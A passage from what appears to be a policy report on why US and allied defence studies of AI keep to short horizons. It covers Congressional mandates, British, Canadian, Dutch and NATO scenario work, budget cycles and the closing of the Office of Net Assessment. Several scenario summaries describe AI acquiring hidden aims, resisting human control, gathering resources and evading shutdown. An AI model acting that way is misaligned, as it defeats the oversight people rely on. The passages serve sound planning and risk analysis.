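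The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. He must publish the unclassified part and may add a classified annex. The committee then continues until the end of 2027, with no further report due. Basumallik and colleagues thought these eleven months could matter more than the report, because members could use the time to put their policies into practice, but only if Congress kept asking about progress.

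Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already written to the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, on 3 March 2026 with suggestions for the committee and a request for a staff briefing within 60 days. The full letter is in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised many national security officials the year before, and he did not want that to happen again.

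He wanted the committee to examine six subjects:

- how far China's best AI is behind America's, and whether officials can predict what a Chinese model will do before its release
- what Chinese scientists and leaders believe about the opportunities and risks of general AI
- whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and give one country a lasting lead
- how Chinese developers test their models for dangers to national security, compared with American companies
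- how China might sabotage or manipulate American models during their development
- how the United States could detect secret AI projects, for example from their use of power, cooling and chips

These are better questions than most official studies of AI have started with, because intelligence officers could look for the answers. A satellite can see, for example, an unexplained data centre that draws as much electricity as a small city. Banks also admitted that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, and thought the Pentagon should prepare for both.

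Sixteen months after the review commission urged Congress to race China to general AI with a Manhattan Project, Banks was still asking in the letter what China's leaders thought about general AI and whether they were trying to build AI that improves itself. The commission should have had good answers to both questions before making its recommendation.

### Proposals for the 2027 defence law

With Honor Action (2026), a group that supports military veterans in Congress, wanted the Pentagon to do more than form a committee. In March it asked senators to use the defence law for 2027 to require the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to cover China's progress towards general AI and what it means for American security. It also asked them to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for preparing the department for highly advanced AI.

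Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a much longer version of the second idea in a draft dated 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The draft would amend the same section of the 2019 law under which RAND had studied the Pentagon's readiness for AI, and would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with permanent duties, expert staff and annual reports to Congress.

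Harrigan's staff would first define several levels of general AI by what a system could do, such as help make biological weapons, deceive people, act without supervision or carry out AI research. They would run wargames to see how such systems might cause a crisis or ruin existing military plans. They would then write response plans, including whom to call at the AI companies and data centres, and check whether the Pentagon had the legal powers and people to carry them out. Within a year, the chief AI officer would have to produce a plan for building the findings into the military's contingency plans.

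This sequence is the most practical part of the draft. A definition with levels avoids an argument over whether general AI has "arrived", and each level can have its own response. Harrigan also wanted at least half of the technical staff to have graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. Staff would also work in AI companies or laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. These requirements address the shortage of time and expertise that could weaken the steering committee.

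He also revived the Manhattan Project idea as a subject for study. His staff would assess whether a secure, Pentagon-led project to build general AI was worthwhile, where it should be located, who should command it, how to keep spies out and how other countries would react. The government should study these questions before it pays for a project, a step the review commission had skipped.

It is not clear how much of this survived. The House adopted an amendment by Harrigan by voice vote, as part of a large group. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of the amendments, *H.R. 8800*, summarizes it as tracking China's AI and preparing to counter adversaries' AI, with no mention of general AI, so the adopted text may be narrower than the June draft. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper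 and Burke, 2026) could compare it only with a Senate committee's version. Congress had not settled the final law in early December.

### What the mandate leaves out

Section 1535 is a large improvement on the instructions behind the earlier studies. It requires the Pentagon's most senior officials to look beyond existing AI, consider several time horizons and study what rivals may do. If they do this well, Allen and Chan's complaint about short horizons will no longer apply to the Pentagon. Their complaint about transformative effects is harder to answer, because Congress asked mainly about effects on the Pentagon itself, which leaves gaps that RAND's five problems show.

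| RAND's problem | Section 1535 | Harrigan's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapon | Covered, through adversaries' use of AI and defences against it | Covered, through wargames and analysis of China |
| Shift in power | Military effects only | Military effects and competition with China, but not the economy at home |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Covered only if the committee counts terrorists as adversaries | Covered, through levels of general AI and limits on its spread |
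| AI with agency | Human override of the Pentagon's own systems | Levels based on autonomy and deception; training for senior leaders on control |
| Instability | No explicit duty | Strategies to reduce threats caused by the competition |

The committee's mandate only partly covers loss of control. The committee must consider whether a commander can override an AI system that the Pentagon uses, but it does not have to consider what the armed forces should do if a company in California or a laboratory in China loses control of its own system. That is at least as likely, since companies build the most capable models. The Pentagon would probably play some part in the response, perhaps by helping to shut down computers or defend networks, and it would be better to decide its role beforehand. The committee could consider such cases under "risk mitigation", although it has no instruction to do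 so.

Section 1535 leaves out economic power. Its only economic question is what AI will cost the Pentagon. The economic effects of general AI might matter more to a country's military strength than any weapon. If one country used it to grow by 6% a year while a rival grew by 2%, its economy would more than double relative to the rival's in 20 years. It could then outspend the rival on every kind of weapon, even without inventing a new one. Allen and Chan had treated economic superiority as a separate subject in 2017.

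A committee of generals and defence officials is an unusual group to study growth and wages. The co-chairs could get help from economists elsewhere in the government, but the report is due in eight weeks, so they would need to have asked already.

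## Have other governments and alliances looked further ahead?

Not all government studies have focused on the near term. Britain's defence ministry has published studies of the coming decades since 2003, and in the year that Allen and Chan complained about American studies, the Dutch defence ministry helped fund a study that considered general AI and what might come after it. But some studies with long horizons paid little attention to highly capable AI, and some of the studies that took it most seriously looked only about five years ahead.

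### A Dutch study of three stages of AI

De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) complained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, much as Allen and Chan did, that most work on military AI was incremental because it assumed that future armed forces would look like today's and do the same things with better tools. They wrote for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research organisation whose programme on war the Dutch ministry supported, though the views were their own.

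They considered narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, which they defined as AI that exceeds human intelligence at any task. They then asked what each would mean for the armed forces, the defence ministry, all government bodies that deal with security, and a wider network of outside partners.

The Dutch study reported that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century and superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. White House officials had made a compatible forecast in 2016, calling general AI very unlikely within 20 years, and had concluded that it should hardly affect current policy. But the Dutch study pointed out that the middle of the century was within the horizon of long-term defence planning. A warship ordered today may still be in service in 30 years. The same forecast can therefore justify ignoring general AI or planning for it, depending on how long the planner's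 decisions will last.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues' most practical advice was about narrow AI. They expected the United States and China to spend so much on AI weapons that a small country would do better to watch them and buy selectively. It could get more for its money from software that handles personnel, purchasing and stock control, or that helps government departments work together.

The study's advice became vaguer as the AI it considered became more capable. For general AI, it recommended a review of whether the current force structure was robust, and for superintelligence, a "fundamental rethink of defense". An official could start on the first but would have trouble knowing how to begin the second. Still, the study presented the subject to a defence ministry in 2017 and gave a reason it mattered to decisions the ministry was already making.

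### NATO's twenty-year surveys

In March 2020, NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a survey of military technology for 2020 to 2040. Later editions extend to 2043 and 2045. In the 2020 edition, the organization's analysts classed a technology as "disruptive" if they expected it to have a major or even revolutionary effect on the alliance by 2040. They put AI in this group, along with data, autonomy, space technology and hypersonic weapons. They expected much of AI's effect to come from combining it with large amounts of data and autonomous machines.

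NATO looked well beyond five years and expected large effects from narrow AI. But its survey is organised by technology, which makes it useful mainly for deciding what research to fund. It is less useful for working out what allies should do if one country gains a long lead in AI, particularly if that country is a member on which the others depend. NATO sets military targets for its members in a four-year planning cycle, and the survey's findings can affect those targets only after someone translates them into requirements for forces and equipment.

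### Britain's view of 2055

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) covers the period to 2055, fifteen years beyond the American *Global Trends 2040*. It is the seventh edition of a series the ministry's foresight centre began in 2003. The team included people from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, and consulted more than 10,000 people. The report identifies six main causes of change and 22 trends, one of which is that societies and economies will depend more on AI. It also includes five scenarios for the future world order.

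The study looks three decades ahead, but its treatment of AI is surprisingly modest. The team thought that by 2055 language software might be helping to break down barriers between societies, although people were already using chatbots to translate in 2024. It considered AI that develops itself "not an implausible development" in the longer term, but its first example of the possible results was more personalised computer games, followed by others such as holidays in virtual space. President Biden's memorandum, also from 2024, treated much the same possibility as a threat to national security.

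The team did expect AI to affect war. It thought autonomous machines and better surveillance would become more prominent on the battlefield, and that states would combine them with existing forces. This is a reasonable description of the next ten years, but self-improving AI might do much more in thirty. The team also had to cover climate, population, energy, disease and every region of the world, which left only a few pages for AI.

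The findings are not official policy, but the UK Ministry of Defence said every edition had informed major documents such as the National Security Strategy and defence reviews. Early results from the seventh edition contributed to the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defence policy. Defence Online, a trade publication, reported that the finished study would inform the next Strategic Defence Review.

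That review appeared in June 2025, and one of its main proposals for digital technology was a network linking sensors to weapons, to be ready in 2027. It is hard to tell how much the foresight team influenced the review, because a study can "inform" a policy by changing a minister's mind or just by supplying a paragraph of background. The team also planned further papers on what its findings meant for defence, but some were to be classified, so the best evidence of its influence may be secret.

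The foresight team has since moved closer to the people who plan future forces. The ministry turned its foresight centre into Defence Futures in 2024, and later restructured it as Defence Futures and Force Design. This should make it easier for a long-term study to affect what the armed forces buy, provided the study reaches definite conclusions about AI.

### Britain's scenarios for 2030

Officials outside the defence ministry gave highly capable AI much more attention. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) quickly in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety. It also wrote a paper on future risks, consulting more than 50 experts. Both papers accompanied *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that did not represent government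 policy.

To build the scenarios, officials and outside experts listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five:

- how capable AI becomes
- who controls it and who has access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how well countries cooperate

They chose two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed those that seemed implausible or inconsistent, and the experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. GO-Science then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

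| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | Anyone can obtain powerful AI agents, which bring scientific breakthroughs, serious accidents and attacks |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | Narrow AI works as intended but replaces many workers, and the public turns against it |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | Many groups and governments run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with misuse |
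| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | A few companies run very general AI, and one system may be too general for anyone to test fully |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | Progress is slow, and investors look elsewhere |

Two of the five scenarios reach the top of the capability scale, an early form of general AI that can act without human input, set its own goals and improve itself. Three years earlier, analysts at the Congressional Research Service had told Congress that general AI was many decades away. The British officials thought its arrival by 2030 was plausible enough for other officials to test their policies against, though they did not predict it.

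The five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. This is why all five are difficult. The outlook for international politics is also gloomy, since cooperation between countries reaches the middle of the scale only in the scenario where AI falls short of expectations.

### How quickly the scenarios aged

In June 2026, GO-Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced with help from the government's AI Security Institute. Officials cited measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In March 2024, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026, the best models had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours.

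The 2023 scenarios were meant to cover the range of possible futures to 2030, and their lowest outcome for capability was AI that only responded to requests under human oversight. AI had passed that point by the time officials revised the scenarios, less than three years later. In the new set, even the lowest score means that AI writes nearly all code and does many kinds of digital work as well as people.

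The new scenarios cover three levels of AI capability. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows, but AI causes much more disruption in "Open Frontier" because powerful models are available to everyone. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a person working remotely can do. People keep their jobs in "Augmented Growth" but lose them in large numbers in "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Pairing scenarios with equal capability shows how much depends on other factors, such as who has the technology and whether companies use it to replace workers.

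"Take-Off" is the most alarming scenario for defence. The United States controls the best AI systems, with China close behind. Both neglect safety in their hurry, and the leading AI has acquired hidden aims that include resisting human control. GO-Science suggested that even a small lead in AI could leave a rival "blind and defenceless through cyberwarfare", which would encourage governments to take greater risks. Mitre and Predd described similar dangers at RAND: a wonder weapon, AI with its own agency, and instability.

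British officials also examined what happens to a country that depends on another country's AI, a problem that American studies had little reason to consider. In "Take-Off", the United States gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to its best systems several months late. In "Transformation Economy", many countries rely on foreign AI for their defence, and continued access can depend on whether their foreign policy suits the supplier. Britain could lose much of its freedom to use its forces, even if they were well trained and well equipped.

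Each scenario also has an outlook to 2040. In "Slow Burn", for example, governments have more time to prepare but might be caught off guard by a later breakthrough, and China becomes more likely to overtake the United States. The outlooks are only a few paragraphs each, but they deal with the long-term effects of AI more directly than the defence ministry's study of 2055 did.

GO-Science reported that departments across government had used the earlier scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios were in regular demand. It did not identify any defence plan that changed as a result. It wants every department to use the new set as a common starting point, which would at least keep the defence ministry and the Treasury from planning for different AI futures.

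### Canada's security scenarios

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, gave superintelligence even more prominence. It followed a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research organisation, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The government helped to run the workshop, but the published conclusions are those of Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

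They combined five possible rates of progress in AI with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more capable than in 2025, and controllable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
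| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of general AI, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast and destructive war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
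| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to stop anyone from building one |

The paper has no separate scenario for general AI because it treats general AI as a short stage. A developer with one AI as good as a human expert could run many copies of it at high speed, and might soon have something much better. The paper also includes controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers were hoping for it, although the paper doubts that people could control it.

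Cass-Beggs and da Mota argued that even a 5% chance of general AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This is a good argument for preparation, which is a small burden compared with what might happen. It is weaker support for their most ambitious proposal, to prevent anyone anywhere from developing general AI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. That would require agreement between the United States and China, and would delay large benefits as well as dangers. They recognised that Canada could not arrange this alone, and suggested that other governments prepare agreements for the leading powers to join later.

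Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, because the set favours extreme possibilities that governments had neglected. It assumes that less capable AI would be easier to control, so it leaves out a future in which fairly ordinary AI escapes control. Britain's "Open Frontier" scenario describes such a future, in which progress slows but operators still lose control of some systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down. A planner who used only the Canadian set would miss this danger, which requires a much smaller advance in technology than superintelligence does.

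### What outsiders know about Chinese thinking

Outsiders have to judge China's long-range thinking from translated plans, military writing and purchasing records. China's cabinet issued a national AI plan in July 2017, the same month that Allen and Chan published their study. The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It was mainly about research and industry, but it also called for AI in military command, simulation and equipment. The government's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The government also aims to finish modernising its armed forces by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by mid-century.

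These dates are further away than most of the Pentagon's targets for AI, but a distant target doesn't prove that anyone has worked out what AI will be able to do by then. The writing of Chinese military scholars is better evidence of long-term thinking. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's armed forces, reports that some of them expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up with, which would force commanders to leave more decisions to machines. That would be a transformative change, and it would not require general AI.

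It is difficult to know how far these scholars speak for military commanders. They may be arguing for a policy that their superiors have not accepted, or repeating ideas from American publications. Purchasing records show what the armed forces were buying. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI from 2020. Many were for practical things such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and maintenance and logistics software, much like the Pentagon's own purchases. Their data would not have included secret contracts.

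The public evidence supports the conclusion that Chinese officers discussed very large effects from AI while their organisation bought fairly ordinary systems. It does not show whether China's leaders have a military plan for general AI, so Senator Banks's questions about their beliefs are hard to answer from outside.

### Horizon and influence

| Case | Who did the work | Horizon | Most far-reaching AI considered | Known link to defence decisions |
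|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2017 | Researchers with defence ministry funding | Middle of the century | Superintelligence | Advice to the ministry |
| NATO, from 2020 | The alliance's science organisation | Twenty years | AI as one of several disruptive technologies | Indirect, through research and planning |
| Britain, *Global Strategic Trends*, 2024 | Defence ministry's foresight team | 2055 | AI that develops itself, discussed briefly | Informs defence reviews, by the ministry's account |
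| Britain, AI scenarios, 2024 and 2026 | Government science office | 2030, with later outlooks to 2040 | AI better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Used across government; no defence plan identified |
| Canada, 2025 workshop | Research organisation and Privy Council Office | 2030 | Superintelligence | Security officials took part |
| China, from 2017 | Government planners and military scholars | 2030 to the middle of the century | Combat too fast for people to follow | Official targets, but little public evidence about plans |

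Separate foresight offices look further ahead than the people who run AI programmes. But making AI a study's main subject matters more than choosing a distant date. The British defence team looked 31 years ahead and wrote mostly about improvements to existing uses. The British science office and the Canadian workshop considered far larger changes by 2030. The Canadian scenarios and the latest British ones are barely long-term by Allen and Chan's five-year boundary, yet they deal with the transformative effects that Allen and Chan wanted officials to study.

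The recent studies also came after ChatGPT, when general AI was easier to take seriously. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch study came out five years before ChatGPT and *Global Strategic Trends* nearly two years after it.

The publicly visible link between foresight work and defence plans is weak in every case. Britain's defence ministry has the clearest route from foresight to policy, but its foresight team gave highly capable AI little attention. The people who examined it most closely worked outside defence ministries and could only offer their results to military planners. The Pentagon's new steering committee has a stronger formal connection to defence plans than any of them, because its members help decide what the armed forces buy.

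## Why do defence studies keep to the near term?

Officials who commission studies usually want help with something they are responsible for. Frank Kendall, who asked the Defense Science Board to study autonomy, was in charge of developing and buying the Pentagon's equipment. He could pay for a prototype, change how engineers tested software or look for new suppliers, but he could not rewrite American strategy or create a new branch of the armed forces. A study that recommended either would have been of little use to him. His political appointment also ended in January 2017, seven months after the board published its study.

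Other sponsors behaved in much the same way, since officials rarely pay for answers that only somebody else can use. State Department officials who worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons paid Gladstone AI to study catastrophes. The general who ran the Pentagon's new AI centre asked RAND about the Pentagon's readiness for AI.

The sponsor's question explains a good deal, but not everything. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had very broad instructions and still set most of its targets within the decade. Albert Wohlstetter was given a narrow question about the cost of air bases, and his work changed how Americans thought about nuclear deterrence. Something else must matter too, and the most obvious candidate is money.

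### Five years at a time

The Pentagon plans its spending through a cycle that Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence, introduced in the early 1960s. Its stages overlap, and each has a shorter planning horizon than the one before.

| Stage | What officials do | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turn national strategy into guidance about threats and priorities | Open, in principle decades |
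| Programming | Decide which forces and equipment to pay for, on proposals from the armed services and defence agencies | Five years |
| Budgeting | Check the costs and prepare a detailed request to Congress | One year |
| Execution | Spend the money and review the results | Mainly the current year |

The second stage produces the Future Years Defense Program, which covers the year of the budget request and the next four years. Congress considers the program and the request together, and both appear in the title of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026). The senators at that April hearing included Mike Rounds and Jim Banks, who have pressed the Pentagon to study general AI.

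The timing of the autonomy study shows how this affects advisers. When the board published it in June 2016, the armed services were finishing their proposals for the programme running from October 2017 to September 2022. A two-year project to improve the Navy's supply software could fit into that programme or the next one, but a change that would begin to cost money in 2025 was too late for both. Allen and Chan's five-year boundary fell in July 2022, two months before the first programme ended. This is probably a coincidence, but it means that their "long term" was roughly the period for which the Pentagon had no budget figures.

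Most of the money in the programme is already claimed, so an official who wants $50 million a year for something new usually has to take it from a colleague, who will ask what the Pentagon gets for it and when. The board's co-chairs had this sort of problem in mind when they decided against major new programmes, at a time when Congress had capped defence spending by law. A warning that AI may change the sources of military power has no price, owner or delivery date, so officials could all agree with it and still have nothing to put in the budget.

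The cycle explains what studies recommend better than what they examine, because a study costs little. The Pentagon could have paid for a serious study of general AI without cancelling an aircraft. The Office of Net Assessment had a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, or about one dollar in every 40,000 that the Pentagon spent.

### The Pentagon's longest bets

The same budget cycle also produces commitments that last for most of a century. The Navy designed its newest aircraft carriers to serve for about 50 years and expects its next class of ballistic missile submarines to remain in service into the 2080s. The Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and intends to keep flying them into the 2050s. Congress requires the Navy to submit a 30-year shipbuilding plan. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) proposed expanding these commitments, with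 a 46% increase in ship procurement and 26% more for air power.

Every such purchase rests on an assumption about AI, even if no one has written it down. An admiral who orders a carrier in 2027 is assuming that a large ship carrying thousands of people will still be useful in the 2060s, against whatever sensors, missiles and swarms of machines an enemy has by then. The admiral may be right, but the Pentagon is much better at making long commitments than at examining the assumptions behind them.

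An aircraft carrier is easier to fund than a long-range study largely because it has more supporters. It has a shipyard, thousands of workers, their members of Congress, and a navy that wants it. Congress can also spread the cost over many annual budgets. A study that asks whether carriers will be obsolete by 2050 has none of these supporters, and its conclusions may threaten all of them. So the five-year programme can't be the whole reason for short horizons, though it does make long-range ideas harder to fund if they don't come with something to build.

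### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to build machines that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. Japan had recently announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and fear of falling behind helped DARPA win support in Congress. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and by 1993 it had spent about $1 billion.

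The programme had three layers. The bottom layer consisted of faster chips and computers that did many calculations at once. The middle layer covered general abilities such as vision and speech recognition, as well as expert systems, which apply large numbers of rules collected from human specialists. The top layer consisted of three military projects: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA's managers expected these projects to create demand for the research in the lower layers, which would in turn make the projects possible.

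The layers did not fit together as planned. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road near Denver at a slow walking pace. It became faster, but it still handled shadows and changes in light poorly, and DARPA ended the project within a few years. The pilot's assistant worked in simulations but never entered service. DARPA cut its spending on AI sharply in the late 1980s and moved much of the remaining effort to high-performance computing.

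The billion-dollar programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition. DARPA-funded planning software also helped the armed forces move troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, and officials later claimed that this software alone had repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI. But the programme did not produce the general machine intelligence its founders had hoped for, so officials who remembered it had good reason not to promise general intelligence again.

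It is hard to establish how far the memory of the failures of the 1980s held back the studies of 2016. The Defense Science Board preferred modest prototypes and problems that were not too hard, but a tight budget could explain that as well as a learned distrust of grand projects. JASON gave three reasons for its doubts about general AI, and the earlier failures were not among them. Testimony from officials who dropped a proposal because of what had happened to Strategic Computing would be better evidence, but it is hard to find.

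There is also evidence against a lasting effect. In 2003 DARPA started a large programme to build software assistants that could learn and reason, and one of its offshoots became Apple's Siri. In 2004 it held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. So the agency with the most reason to remember the failures was running ambitious AI projects again about ten years after the initiative ended. Memory of the failures may have made officials more careful about promising dates, but it only weakly explains why they did not study what intelligent machines would mean for security.

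### Reputation and expertise

Scientists had their own reasons for caution. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and many of his colleagues agreed. Panels that advise the Pentagon depend on their reputation for sound judgement, and they had little to gain from taking up a subject that many experts considered science fiction.

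But people in defence could still discuss the subject, awkward as it was. JASON invited Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, to talk about general intelligence. Six years later an Army major, Hopkins (2022), wrote *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis on superintelligence, at the Army's Command and General Staff College. He argued that an enemy with such a system could gain a decisive advantage, and that the danger might come in the "mid and possibly near term". He set out four futures for 2040 and wrote a fictional account of how an adversary might use a superintelligence.

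Hopkins finished his thesis in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his acknowledgements he thanked his committee for its patience, because a topic that "exists only in theory" had been hard to fit into a structured programme, and his method was new to the college. The thesis is a student's work and does not represent the Army's view, but three examiners approved it, so an officer who wanted to study the long term could do so. However, Hopkins had no established method to follow and, as far as the thesis shows, no sponsor who wanted the results.

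A lack of expertise may have mattered more than a lack of respectability. By 2016 the organisations working most openly towards general AI were companies and private laboratories, such as DeepMind, which Google owned, and OpenAI, which was a few months old. JASON heard mostly from academics. The Defense Science Board had members from technology companies but wanted their advice on other subjects. Relations with the technology companies worsened in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video programme, and Google chose not to renew its contract.

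The Pentagon has also struggled to keep its own experts. DefenseScoop reported that its chief AI office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff since President Trump's second term began and, according to budget documents, had eliminated its chief technology officer's organisation. Oliverio reported that GAO auditors found a similar shortage in the team responsible for AI oversight. In July 2025, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025), the Pentagon suspended participation in think-tank events, one of the easier ways for officials to hear from people who disagree with them.

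A determined sponsor can get around the shortage of experts. Gladstone's small team interviewed employees of the leading AI companies, and Canadian officials brought intelligence officers and AI researchers together for a day. The shortage makes a long-range study harder to do well, but it is less of an excuse for not commissioning one.

### What secrecy hides

Some long-range work is classified, so the public record almost certainly understates what the Pentagon has considered. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote that many of the Office of Net Assessment's products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in the New York Times, 2025).

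People without access cannot tell how much of this work concerns AI, so it would be wrong to assume either that the files contain a thorough plan for general AI or that they contain nothing about it. The published evidence is a better guide to what officials told Congress, allies and industry to prepare for than to what a secretary of defence may have read in private.

Secrecy also makes long-range work less useful. If two people read an assessment, only they can act on it, and the next secretary may never learn that it exists. Few outsiders can check it for mistakes. If someone proposes closing the office that wrote it, few people can say what would be lost.

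### The closure of the Office of Net Assessment

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which looked 20 to 30 years ahead and which Allen and Chan had exempted from their criticism. His memo reassigned all the office's employees and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

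The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised that the Pentagon would rebuild the Office of Net Assessment in line with its strategic priorities, and said that the decision to restructure it would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" (Bertuca 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). An office meant to study problems before they become pressing will always do badly by that standard.

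The office did have a serious critic in Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, who had complained for years that it spent money on contractors and did not produce the net assessments it was named for. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2020), he described an amendment to halve its budget to $10 million and require it to produce an assessment every year. Grassley (2025) asked the Pentagon early that year for every net assessment the office had written since 2007. He also cited work he considered far from its mission, including a workshop on whether Americans are a warlike people and a study speculating that Vladimir Putin was autistic. He had advised Hegseth in January to close the office, and in *Grassley Praises President Trump’s Move to Shutter DOD’s Office of Net Assessment* his staff quoted him calling it "wasteful and ineffective".

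Andrew Krepinevich, who had worked in the office, took the opposite view in an essay published by CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation. He called the office's budget "dust" by Pentagon standards and argued that, with only about a dozen staff, it had anticipated China's military challenge and the return of great-power competition several decades in advance. Yang (2025), writing from Singapore in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, warned that closing the office would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make it worse at understanding China's strategy.

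Senator Grassley had a fair point, since he should not have had to ask whether the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had produced any net assessments. But The New York Times noted that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and that this sometimes had no tangible or immediate results. It can take years to tell good long-range research from wasted money. Grassley's 2020 proposal to cut the office's budget and require an annual assessment would have dealt with his complaint and kept the work going.

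Hegseth's wider reforms made other long-range jobs harder to defend. The Department of Defense's *Workforce Acceleration Recapitalization Initiative Organizational Review*, its 2025 guidance for reorganising its workforce, set one test for every post: if it did not exist and "we were at war tomorrow, would we create it?" Managers were to merge, restructure or abolish any post that failed. The test is useful for finding unnecessary paperwork, but very few posts whose work is meant to matter in 20 years could pass it.

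The office appears to exist again. The online encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites a *Washington Post* report (Dan Lamothe, Noah Robertson and Ellen Nakashima, 24 October 2025) that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it, and adds that its budget is smaller. However, in an August 2026 list of senior officials, the Department of Defense's historians (2026) recorded only that Hegseth had abolished the office and its director's post in March 2025.

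The two accounts can both be right. The historians put the post in a section for positions that the Pentagon has abolished or reduced in rank, and they might not give a separate entry to a restored office with a less senior head. So in December 2026 the office is most likely smaller, with less access to the secretary. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment* recounted that when officials planned to move the office under the Pentagon's policy chief about a decade earlier, members of Congress valued that access enough to propose a law to keep the office reporting directly to the secretary.

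The Pentagon had closed a similar office before. Donald Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation in October 2001 to challenge the Pentagon's habits, and put a retired admiral, Arthur Cebrowski, in charge. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the office as "rudderless" after Cebrowski died in November 2005, and the Pentagon closed it within a year and moved its staff elsewhere. The Office of Net Assessment lasted much longer, with 41 years under Andrew Marshall and another ten under his successor, James Baker, but it too depended on having a defence secretary who wanted it.

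### The end of Global Trends

The intelligence agencies lost their long-range forecasters five months after Hegseth's order. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation that abolished the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*. Her office said it would shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025).

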